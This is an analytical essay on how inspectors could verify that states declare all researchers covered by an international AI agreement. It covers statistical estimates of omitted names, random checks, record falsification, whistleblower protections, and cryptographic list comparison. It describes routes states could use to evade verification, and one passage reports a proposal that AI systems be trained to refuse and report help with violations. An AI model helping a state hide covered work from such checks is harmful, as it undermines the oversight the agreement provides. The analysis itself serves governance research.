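Accounts differ on whether Flyorov's letter had any effect. The Linda Hall Library credits it with prompting Stalin to start a bomb programme, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. In the museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, a historian of the Soviet bomb points out that in October 1941 a spy had already sent Moscow a British report that judged a bomb feasible. Soviet officials did nothing with the report at first, partly because the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. In September 1942, after further intelligence about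 German research, Stalin ordered work to begin.

The spy's report was also far more informative than the missing papers. From their absence, Flyorov could tell that somebody was keeping fission research secret, but not where the work was, who was doing it or how far it had got.

A verifier looking for hidden AI research would seldom see such a clear change. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, and the 2025 draft agreement would stop states from helping anyone publish banned research, so honest researchers would stop publishing on these topics at the same time as hidden ones. A researcher who publishes nothing at all could still stand out. If 40 colleagues leave frontier research together and 39 are soon writing about medical imaging or weather forecasts, the verifier has a reason to ask about the fortieth.

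### The diplomats without files

In 2015 the United States disclosed that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. They had stolen data on 21.5 million people, including officials, their spouses and job applicants. American authorities blamed China, which denied it.

The theft put CIA officers posing as diplomats in Beijing at risk of exposure. China had a list of the embassy's declared staff. DW's *CIA withdraws officers from Beijing* reports that real diplomats had been through State Department background checks and the CIA officers had not, so anyone with both sets of records could look for declared staff who had no State Department file. The Diplomat (2015) quotes a Washington Post report on the State Department records: "Anybody not on that list could be a CIA officer." The CIA withdrew officers from the embassy as a precaution.

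War on the Rocks reports that the State Department stopped publishing its register of Foreign Service officers in 1974 because of this danger.

The withdrawal shows that the CIA took the risk seriously, but not that China had identified anyone by this method. The Council on Foreign Relations set out the theory in an analysis of the breach and questioned whether it was true. The best evidence that China used stolen data in some way comes from Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*. Three former officials said that from about 2013 Chinese intelligence rapidly identified undercover CIA officers who flew to Africa and Europe, in some cases as soon as they cleared passport control. American officials believed that China had combined stolen personnel, travel and health data, but they had no conclusive proof.

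The dates complicate the OPM part of this theory. DW places the theft in 2014 and 2015, after the first identifications. Foreign Policy says that American intelligence knew of an initial breach in 2012, and that nobody is sure when it began. If the later dates are right, China must have found the first officers another way. Travel records are plausible, since two former CIA officials recalled that Chinese services had built databases of flights and passengers by about 2010.

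William Evanina, who led American counterintelligence, told the Los Angeles Times that data from breaches had "absolutely" helped to unmask agents, according to *China and Russia cross-referencing OPM data, other hacks to out US spies*. OODA Loop's *China and Russia are using hacked data to target U.S. spies* (2015), which relays the same newspaper's reporting, lists security clearance applications, airline records and medical insurance forms among the hacked databases.

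Foreign Policy also reports that American officials concluded Russia had identified some of the CIA staff at the Moscow embassy, probably because their salary payments differed from those of real diplomats. A verifier could look for similar pay differences in an AI laboratory. If a supposed database engineer earns five times as much as the other database engineers, the job title may be false.

China and Russia benefited from inconsistencies in US personnel files, which nobody had removed because the United States hadn't prepared the files for a foreign reader. A treaty verifier would lack this advantage, because a state that agrees to open its insurance records to inspectors knows years in advance who will read them and can give each hidden researcher an ordinary file. Surprise requests for old records would leave the state less time to do this.

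### Estimating how many names are missing

A verifier can use a second list to estimate how many people the declaration omits, even without being able to name them all. Suppose a state declares 4,000 people, and the verifier compiles its own list of 3,000 from papers, conference programmes and model credits and finds 2,400 names on both.

The declaration therefore includes 80 per cent of the people on the verifier's list (2,400 out of 3,000). If it includes the same share of everyone in the field, then 4,000 is 80 per cent of the total, and the total is 5,000:

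total = (declared × independent) ÷ both = (4,000 × 3,000) ÷ 2,400 = 5,000

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Here the estimate implies that the state has left out 1,000 people. The verifier has the names of 600 of them on its own list and can ask the state about each one. The other 400 are on neither list. Chance alone would make the total uncertain by only about 60 in either direction.

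The method fails for anyone whom the state has hidden from both lists. Suppose another 150 people have never published, have no public profile and are not on the declaration. None of the three numbers changes, so the estimate is still 5,000, although the true total is now 5,150. The estimate wouldn't change even if the state had hidden 1,500 people this way. The calculation corrects for people whom each list misses by accident, but a competent state would omit people deliberately.

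Ordinary differences between people also cause errors. Prominent people are easier for anyone compiling a list to find, so estimates of this kind tend to be too low. Suppose the field really has 6,000 people. Two thousand of them are prominent, and the state declares them all. The verifier's list has 1,800 of these. The other 4,000 are less well known, and their chances of being on one list don't depend on whether they are on the other. The state declares 2,000 of them, the verifier's list has 1,200, and 600 are on both. In total, there are 4,000 declared names, 3,000 on the verifier's list and 2,400 on both, as before. The formula again gives 5,000, which this time is 1,000 too low.

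Mistakes in matching names push the estimate up. Chinese names in particular can look alike in English, and many researchers have changed employers. If the verifier failed to recognise 5 per cent of the true matches, the overlap would fall from 2,400 to 2,280 and the estimated total would rise to about 5,260. That error of about 260 people would be larger than a typical hidden team.

A verifier could reduce some of these errors by using a third list and making separate estimates for companies, universities and junior staff. But it should not accuse a state of hiding 400 people based only on a formula. The 600 names are much better evidence, because the state has to explain where each of those people works.

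### Checking people at random

The verifier could choose a few people and establish exactly where they work and what they do, instead of comparing whole lists. Suppose 150 of 5,000 known researchers secretly work on a covered project, and inspectors fully check 100 of the 5,000, chosen at random. Each person chosen has a 97 per cent chance of not being on the project, so the chance that none of the 100 is on it is about 0.97^100, or 5 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 150.

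Inspectors would pick three omitted researchers on average, and one may be enough. If one of them has no good explanation for the past two years, inspectors can ask about their managers, colleagues and place of work.

The verifier has to draw the sample from its own list of known researchers. If it drew from the declaration, it could check all 4,000 names without finding anyone the state had left off.

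The 95 per cent also depends on every check working. Baker and colleagues note that the value of interviews depends on whether accomplices can lie undetected. Scher points out that the CIA and NSA require all their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. He thinks even a weak signal from a test could be a useful reason to investigate further.

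The list of 5,000 is the other weak point, because inspectors can pick only those hidden researchers who are on it. If the state replaces 30 of the team's 150 members each year with unknown graduates, the list will cover less of the team over time. The table shows the effect on a sample of 100, assuming the list stays at 5,000 names.

| Hidden team members on the verifier's list | Chance of finding at least one if every check works | Chance if half the checks work |
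|---|---|---|
| 150 (at the start) | 95% | 78% |
| 77 (after three years) | 79% | 54% |
| 49 (after five years) | 63% | 39% |
| 16 (after ten years) | 28% | 15% |

Inspectors could compensate by enlarging the sample or repeating the exercise. If half the checks fail at the start, checking about 200 people instead of 100 restores the 95 per cent chance.

How inspectors treat refusals may matter more than sample size. Suppose the state says that four of the 100 people sampled are unavailable for national security reasons. If the inspectors replace them, the state can remove every hidden researcher they pick in the same way, and the chance of finding one falls to almost nothing. The inspectors should keep the four in the sample and record them as unresolved. Some may be doing lawful military work, but the inspectors learn something useful if the state refuses access to exactly the people whose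 public career records stop.

Random checks also help because the state cannot predict who will be checked next. It has to prepare a convincing story for all 150 team members, while the inspectors need to examine only 100 people.

### Why most flags would be wrong

A verifier with access to large databases might prefer to screen everybody. Suppose a country has 20,000 AI researchers, of whom 150 are hidden. A test flags people who have left their employer and stopped publishing and attending conferences. It catches 90 per cent of the hidden researchers, but also flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

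| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden researchers | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Everyone else | about 993 | about 18,857 | 19,850 |
| Total | about 1,128 | about 18,872 | 20,000 |

Only 135 of the 1,128 people flagged, about 12 per cent, are hidden researchers. The test wrongly flags only a small share of innocent people, but most flags are still wrong because there are 132 innocent people for every hidden researcher.

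The test would still be useful. A flagged researcher would have a 12 per cent chance of being on the hidden team, 16 times the 0.75 per cent chance for a researcher chosen at random. Inspectors would save a great deal of time by starting with the flagged people, provided that neither they nor the press treated a flag as an accusation.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few hidden researchers. If the test flagged 1 per cent of innocent people instead of 5, about 40 per cent of the people it flagged would be hidden researchers. If it caught all 150 hidden researchers but still flagged 5 per cent of innocent people, that share would be only 13 per cent.

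A second test can greatly reduce the number of false flags if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the verifier applied another test with the same error rates to the 1,128 people flagged by the first, about 122 hidden researchers and 50 innocent people would remain, so about 71 per cent of those still flagged would be hidden researchers. However, the two tests together would miss 28 of the 150 hidden researchers, compared with 15 for the first test alone.

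But the two tests might wrongly flag the same people. A researcher who has a child or falls seriously ill may stop publishing, stop travelling and go on reduced pay at the same time. A search of travel records would then clear hardly any of the innocent people flagged by a search of publications. An interview would be a better second test, because the person can explain what happened.

China's identification of CIA officers, if it happened as American officials believe, started with a much easier problem. An embassy has far fewer staff than a large country has AI researchers, and China would have assumed from the start that some embassy staff were spies. Wrongly suspecting a real diplomat also did China little harm. A verifier looking for hidden AI researchers would be searching among thousands of people, most of them innocent, and each mistake could damage a career and weaken support for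 the agreement.

### Six routes against five checks

The next table rates how well each kind of check would detect each route for keeping people off the list. "Strong" means the check would probably give the verifier a good reason to ask about some of the omitted people, "fair" means it might, and "weak" means it would usually miss them. Ratings with an asterisk are inferred from how the route works. The others draw on a documented case, often from another field.

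| Route | Payroll and insurance | Publications and profiles | Travel records | Interviews | Compute monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military and intelligence posts | Fair: unusual pay reportedly exposed CIA staff in Moscow | Fair: a known career stops, as Wang Ganchang's did | Weak\*: the state can keep them at home | Weak: Iran refused access to Fakhrizadeh for years | Fair\*: a large site is visible, but a small one may not be |
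| University posts | Weak\*: the employer and salary are genuine | Strong: Iranian papers gave inspectors specific questions | Weak\*: academics travel for many innocent reasons | Fair: Iran answered some questions and refused others | Weak: many experiments fit on one server |
| Cover companies and false names | Fair: Taiwanese prosecutors documented payments to fronts | Fair\*: papers stop under the real name | Weak\*: the state can issue a passport in the false name | Fair\*: an invented past is hard to defend, but inspectors must find the person first | Fair\*: the company has to get its chips from somewhere |
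| Foreign contractors and dual nationals | Fair\*: another state holds tax and bank records | Fair\*: profiles may name the contractor but not the client | Fair\*: other states record visits, but remote staff may make none | Strong\*: the verifier can meet them without the project state's consent | Fair\*: a declared cluster may have records of foreign logins |
| Divided work | Weak\*: the job and salary stay the same | Weak\*: careers continue as before | Weak\*: nobody has to move | Fair\*: hundreds of people know part of the work | Fair: output may exceed what declared staff could produce, as with lobbying firms' revenue |
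| Early hiring | Fair\*: start dates may show a team moving together | Strong\*: old papers survive, but new graduates have none | Weak\*: travel need not change | Fair: South African staff helped inspectors reconstruct a past programme | Weak\*: permitted training looks lawful |

Twenty-one of the 30 ratings are inferences, because nobody has run these checks on AI researchers. Only three ratings are strong, and two of those depend on papers that researchers published under their own names.

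Travel records rate worst, although they reportedly helped China against the CIA. Intelligence officers have to cross borders to meet their sources, and each trip creates a new record. An AI engineer can work for years without leaving the city, and exit controls like China's make the lack of foreign travel less conspicuous. Border records are most useful against false names. A government can issue a real passport in an invented name, but the holder's face and fingerprints may match a different name in another country's database.

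Payroll checks are bad at catching omitted researchers whose jobs are real, but they are better at exposing organisations, such as shell companies with large payrolls and no sales.

Divided work is the hardest row to improve, because some of it may be lawful. If the state has under-reported the hours, more detailed records might help. Scher notes that companies look at network activity and badge entries to catch employees who secretly have a second job. An inspector could use the same records to check whether a supposed occasional adviser is in the building every day.

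A hidden team's results might also reveal that it exists. Scher suggests that outside evaluators test AI models for improvements that the declared research cannot explain. This check doesn't require anyone's name, but it does require access to the model, so it can't find a project that keeps its model secret. Researchers are also still poor at predicting how good a model should be from the resources that went into it.

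### How much does compute monitoring add?

Of the cross-checks, compute monitoring depends least on what anyone says about the staff. A hidden team needs chips whether it works for an army, a university or a shell company, so finding its chips could expose researchers who were kept off the list in several different ways.

Satellite detection is limited mainly by the size of the data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Many of the experiments that lead to better training methods need far fewer chips than that.

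Tracing chips through sales records helps, but leaves large gaps. Epoch AI, a research group cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the companies. A verifier who knows who owns the chips may still not know where they are. Epoch AI has identified the sites of about 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites and a dedicated verifier could find more.

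Six of the eight proposals include satellite surveillance, but only two include monitoring where researchers work. A personnel list could help find the smaller sites that satellites miss. If the verifier finds that five specialists in large-scale training commute to the same undeclared warehouse, it knows which building to inspect.

This combination will become less useful as AI systems take over research. Scher observes that most AI research now requires both human experts and compute, but that research done by sufficiently capable AI would require only compute. The verifier would then have few commuters to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden chips to become harder to find over the same period if dangerous systems need less compute, because the verifier would have to look for smaller sites among many more ordinary buildings.

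### Which records could the state falsify?

The declaring state could most easily falsify the records that its own offices keep, such as tax and social insurance files, the company register, identity cards, school and university certificates, and border records. It could also order a state-owned bank to change an account, or a laboratory to delete its access logs. Baker and colleagues propose attaching monitoring devices to AI chips. Both sides would vet the devices, so that neither had to trust the other's logs. Many of these devices don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested.

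The state has much less control over records abroad. It can't change another country's immigration database, a foreign chipmaker's sales records, published papers, or saved copies of online profiles. Interviews fall in between, because the state can coach the people it controls but not a former colleague who has moved to another country.

| Record | Who usually keeps it | Could the declaring state falsify it? |
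|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax and social insurance | The state | Yes |
| Private health insurance | An insurer in the state | Probably, with the insurer's help |
| Published papers | Journals and libraries worldwide | No, but it can stop new ones |
| Exit and entry stamps | The state and the countries people visit | Only its own half |
| Interview answers | The person | Partly, by coaching or pressure |
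| Chip sales | Manufacturers and dealers, often abroad | Only for domestic sales |
| Satellite images | The verifier | No, but it can disguise the building |

It is easy to falsify one record but harder to make them all agree. An invented job needs a salary, tax payments, pension contributions and an employer with an office. If the state needed 50 clerks to keep these consistent for a team of 150, and all the clerks understood why, 200 people would know the secret. At the higher of the two leak rates in Grimes's model, this would raise the chance of a leak within five years from 17 to 21 per cent. A government that keeps all these records in one central database might need only two or three trusted administrators, and the added risk would be negligible.

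Inspectors can check the state's records against foreign ones. For example, the state's insurance files might show that an engineer worked in Chengdu throughout 2027, while a foreign border database puts the same engineer in Singapore for three months of that year. One such mismatch may be a clerical error, but if inspectors find the same kind for 30 engineers at one company, someone probably wrote the insurance files afterwards.

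A leaked or stolen record may also be fake. Beria suspected in 1941 that the information from the Soviet Union's British spies was too good to be true, and he delayed acting on a report that turned out to be accurate. A verifier who received a leaked payroll from a secret AI laboratory would have the same problem. The declaring state might have planted it to send inspectors to the wrong city, or a rival might have forged it to wreck the agreement. The verifier could test the payroll against a record that neither of them controls, such as by checking whether the people on it were publishing about large-scale training until a few months before their supposed start dates.

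## What rules would close the gaps, and what would they cost?

A cross-check can show that a name is missing, but the verifier can do little about it unless the agreement requires the state to declare that person and to answer questions. Several ways of leaving people out rely on loose wording, which better drafting could fix. Others involve lying, and in those cases the verifier needs either the right to meet people or a source willing to talk.

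### Rules about who counts

An agreement could limit divided work by counting a project's total hours as well as each person's. In the earlier example, 400 people who each gave 15 per cent of their time did the work of 60 full-time staff, and the state had to name none of them. Suppose the state instead had to declare any project that used the work of more than ten full-time staff, and name everyone who gave it at least 20 hours a quarter. It would then need more than 1,560 people to do the same work without naming anyone. Adding up each person's hours across all covered projects would also stop the state from keeping people below 20 hours by splitting one project into six on paper.

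This rule would make the list much longer, since all 400 part-timers would be on it. If AI agents do most of the work, a project with few human hours may still be large, so the rule would also have to count chips or the agents' running time.

To cover military and intelligence staff, the agreement could count people by the work they do, whoever employs them. Governments might accept this only if inspectors handled those entries differently. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues allows something similar for chips: sensitive data centres could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. A state could put its military researchers in an annex that only a few inspectors may read. But the draft also requires the international body to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese verification efforts, so the annex would need an exception.

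If every state with a link to a person had to declare them, foreign contractors and dual nationals could no longer be left off both countries' lists. Canada would then have to name Anna, the engineer in Montevideo, no matter which of the five facts about her it preferred to use. The duty should cover only what a government knows or can find in its own records. Otherwise, China would have to question its citizens in American laboratories about their work.

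A look-back date would make it harder to keep researchers off the list through early hiring, especially if the date falls before serious negotiations began, because changing jobs in the last few months would then make no difference. The list would also include people who left the field years ago, but one line giving their last covered job and present employer should be enough. New graduates would still be missing until they started covered work.

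These rules do less to stop a state from hiding researchers in university posts and shell companies. A professor whose grant pays for part of a covered project would count towards the project's total, but only if the state admitted what the grant was for. A state that sets up a shell company or prints a false identity card has already decided to break the rules, but it still has to explain what happened to the real person.

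### From a missing name to a challenge

Suppose the verifier's own list includes Daniel, an engineer who published papers on large-scale training until 2026. He has left his company and isn't on the state's declaration. Article XI of the 2025 draft lets any state raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify it within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification. A personnel clause could use the same deadlines as the draft and require the state to give Daniel's current employer, role and dates, with some evidence from a source the state doesn't control.

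If the verifier learned about Daniel from a spy, asking about him could expose the spy. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes this as a general dilemma for states with intelligence about a violation. The verifier could reduce the risk by asking about people in batches, with Daniel among 50 names drawn from public papers.

The state may reply that it left Daniel out by mistake, and a grace period for corrections would encourage it to admit this. He may have emigrated, which the verifier can check with the country he moved to. If he has moved to a permitted job or to secret military work, inspectors should be able to meet him in person at short notice, say within two days. The state could still coach him in that time, but less thoroughly than if it had two months.

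Under the draft, Daniel's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An official in the room might protect him from bullying, but would also make him unlikely to say anything useful. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree in advance which questions the verifier may ask, so that the state can learn from its employees afterwards if an interviewer pressed them for secrets. That would make it easier for the state to keep its official out of the room.

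Lie detection is more contentious. Scher would sponsor research into it, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

If the state refuses the interview or its account isn't credible, the draft allows a challenge inspection. The state must open the suspected site within 24 hours, and until then officials may check people and vehicles as they leave. But this right is no use if nobody knows where Daniel works, so the agreement would need a separate right to see a person.

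Challenge inspections also require consensus in the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. As drafted, the rule would apparently let either country block an inspection of itself. Scher suggests search warrants from an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted, so that the government would at least not decide individual cases.

Even without a veto, governments may hesitate to accuse each other. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari drew on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties for *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They observe that states don't request challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation.

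The same idea would work for missing names. A name still unexplained after five days would trigger an interview, and refusing the interview would trigger a finding of breach. Neither step would require a vote. In the earlier example, 600 names were on the verifier's list but not on the declaration. If paperwork resolved nine in ten of those, 60 interviews would remain, which a small team could manage in a few months.

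### When no record exists

None of this helps the verifier find someone it has never heard of. For that, it would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined who blows the whistle and what happens to them. They drew 30 cases, dating from 1978 to 2020, at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, a group in Washington. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on most cases, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. Where they couldn't establish a fact in every case, they give a range that runs from counting every unknown as a "no" to counting every unknown as a "yes".

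| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| Knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing | At least 90% |
| Acted at least partly for moral reasons | At least 87% |
| Had some financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |

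Secret agencies produce whistleblowers. Intelligence was the most common industry in the sample, with a fifth of the cases, and three cases involved the NSA. However, 73 per cent of the cases took place in the United States, where a whistleblower can go to newspapers and courts that the government doesn't control.

The second row of the table is discouraging for a verifier. Nearly all these people understood what their organisation was doing, but a state that divides its project carefully would keep most of its staff from knowing that. About 80 per cent of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives, and a hidden project would vet people at that level most thoroughly.

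Whistleblowing can also be slow. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but half reported it internally first. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years, by which time a hidden team might have finished its model.

In every case in the sample, somebody spoke up successfully, and most of the cases are famous. The study therefore can't show what share of people who know about wrongdoing ever report it, which is what a verifier would most like to know. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and think the bias towards famous cases helps explain why so few people in the sample sought anonymity.

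Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers. Few of the 30 people in the sample had a financial motive, but only four had used a formal process that could have paid them. The SEC, the American financial regulator, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Unless the penalties were very high, Beri and Baker would offer AI whistleblowers a larger share, because these whistleblowers may be giving up exceptionally lucrative careers.

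The 2025 draft makes rewards optional, since governments may see them as paying citizens to defect. The SEC pays its rewards out of fines, but a government that breaks a treaty may never pay a fine, so the other parties would have to set up a fund.

Paying for tips would also attract bad ones. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and paid 47 people, and its office for sorting tips has only 30 to 50 employees. An international office would also have to handle tips invented by rival governments. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can confirm the allegation independently.

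### Getting the message out

The draft is firmer on protection than on money. Article X covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report a violation in good faith, as well as relatives and close associates who help or are at risk. Falsified declarations count as violations. States may not dismiss, threaten, prosecute or imprison these people or restrict their movement, and confidentiality agreements can't stop them from reporting. They and their families would get asylum or humanitarian protection, with travel documents and help in leaving.

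There are American precedents for giving AI whistleblowers refuge. A 1949 law lets up to 100 defectors a year settle in the country with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. But Scher and colleagues note that asylum under the 1951 Refugee Convention depends on a well-founded fear of persecution, and states might have to amend or supplement the convention to cover AI whistleblowers.

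A government that hides a project is unlikely to honour these promises to someone who exposes it, and may not let that person leave the country. The protection is therefore strongest for people already abroad, such as foreign contractors, former staff and relatives.

Whistleblowers also need a safe way to reach the verifier. Baker and colleagues point out that encrypted messages do not protect someone whose room is under video surveillance or whose computer the state has compromised. They therefore propose that relevant employees regularly visit a building the verifier controls. All visits would last the same length of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed.

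During the visit, an employee could read their employer's declarations on a screen that neither side's representative can see. The same arrangement would work for a personnel list. An engineer could read the entries for their own team and privately tell the verifier if any colleagues were missing.

The people who came on these visits would be former colleagues, suppliers, technicians and officials, since the state would not send its hidden team. They might know only that someone had left for a job nobody would discuss.

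As AI replaces more staff, fewer people will be left to report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training, but it would need people to do so, and those people might reveal it.

### The price of being listed

A personnel list gives a foreign government a file on several thousand people that will contain more than their names. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that even narrow compliance data can expose a laboratory's plans when a rival combines it with data on power consumption, satellite images, hiring and publications. For example, if a company's next declaration showed 30 new inference engineers, a rival might guess that the company was about to release a model. Future AI systems may also extract more from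 today's stored lists than anyone can now.

The direct burden on ordinary researchers would be fairly small. If 4,000 people each made two half-day visits a year, they would lose about 18 working years in total. Suspicion would fall more heavily on some researchers than on others. A researcher who took a year off to care for a parent might have to explain this to foreign inspectors, and their own government might question them too. The state should therefore keep the queries confidential, and the verifier should delete a researcher's file once it has settled the matter.

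Good interviewers would be expensive because they would have to know enough about AI to recognise a false job description. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors. AI companies would also want to hire the best interviewers, who would arrive knowing who worked on what at rival companies.

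The private interview also exposes researchers to recruitment. If no official from Daniel's country can hear what he tells the verifier, an intelligence officer posing as an inspector can offer him money or a job. Agreed questions would help only if Daniel reported the offer. Scher also lists sting operations, in which investigators pretend to recruit for a secret project to see who accepts. After a few stings, a researcher could not tell a real job offer from a test or an approach by a foreign spy.

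The gravest risk is that researchers could be physically attacked, and the killings of Iranian physicists show that this is not just a theoretical worry. Article XII of the draft allows military action as a last resort against projects that aim at superintelligence, and its notes cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. The measures it lists target chips and facilities, and states are supposed to limit harm to civilians where practical, but the article doesn't expressly forbid attacks on researchers. An attacker could use a list that links people to buildings to identify the sites with the staff who were hardest to replace.

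An agreement could keep home addresses off the list, store workplaces separately from names, and forbid using the list to target the people on it. The first two measures limit what a thief or a corrupt official can take. The ban protects researchers only if the government that holds the list intends to honor it.

### Comparing lists without showing them

Encryption could reduce this exposure by letting each side learn which names appear on both lists without revealing the rest. Turning the names into codes with a shared public formula isn't enough, because either side could run the formula on every name in ten years of conference programmes and see which codes matched.

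A method called private set intersection prevents this with secret keys. In one version, a public formula first turns each name into a number, *h*. The state raises *h* to a secret power *a*, the verifier raises it to a secret power *b*, and each keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. They exchange the results, and each applies its own power to the other's numbers. The order makes no difference:

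(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a

A name on both lists therefore ends up as the same number. With a prime of 23, *h* = 4, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the state sends 18 and the verifier sends 12. The verifier raises 18 to the power of 5, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 3. The state raises 12 to the power of 3, divides by 23 and also gets a remainder of 3. Real systems use numbers so large that neither side can feasibly work out the other's key or test guesses at the names.

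In the earlier example, the verifier would learn that 2,400 of its 3,000 names were on the declaration and 600 were not. It would learn nothing about the other 1,600 declared people except their number. The state would not see the verifier's list either, which would help protect spies and informants. However, the verifier would have to reveal any name it asked about.

The method has three weaknesses. The verifier could fill its list with thousands of guesses to find out who does covered work, so the agreement would have to cap the list's length. Changing one letter in a name produces an unrelated number, so spelling differences could hide true matches. If they hid 5 per cent of them, 120 declared people would appear to be missing. A state could also make a hidden researcher's name match by adding it to the encrypted list without writing a real entry. To deter this, the agreement could require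 the state to seal every entry in advance and open a few that the verifier picked at random. Scher mentions a similar signed record for companies' software code, which inspectors could audit later.

Encryption also cannot reveal a person on neither list, such as an unknown graduate, because neither side has a number to compare.

### Would it work, and would states agree to it?

Aaron Scher has argued that the main obstacle is a lack of political will rather than physical impossibility. He thinks governments could keep track of the few hundred researchers who matter most, and that leaders who feared AI might cause human extinction would accept quite invasive checks. His June 2026 paper is more guarded and describes him as uncertain how easily countries could verify limits on research.

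Baker and colleagues consider the reliability of personnel checks unclear. *Additional research for Plan A*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario for an international agreement, says the project's forecasters had differing intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, though they expect further work to improve the analysis a good deal.

Daley is more doubtful that states would allow the access. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it would tolerate and how much spying it feared, not on seismology. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

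Daley expects a similar cycle with AI. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Encryption can limit what a single comparison reveals, but governments would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

Rivals have sometimes accepted intrusive inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But private interviews with a country's best engineers would intrude much further than those inspectors did, since they stayed at the gate and were looking for missiles.

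The optimistic case also assumes that leaders on both sides will come to fear the same thing. A government that believes a lead in AI would be decisive and lasting has strong reason to keep its best people off the list and little reason to allow interviews. Scher's argument is persuasive about what frightened governments could do, but Daley's is a better guide to how governments are likely to behave before they are that frightened.

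Daley recommends joint technical tests before negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists spent two decades on such work for the nuclear test ban, and similar work for AI would need much shorter cycles. A personnel list would be inexpensive to test. Each country could pick one willing company, declare its staff but deliberately omit 20 names, and see how many of them the other side found.
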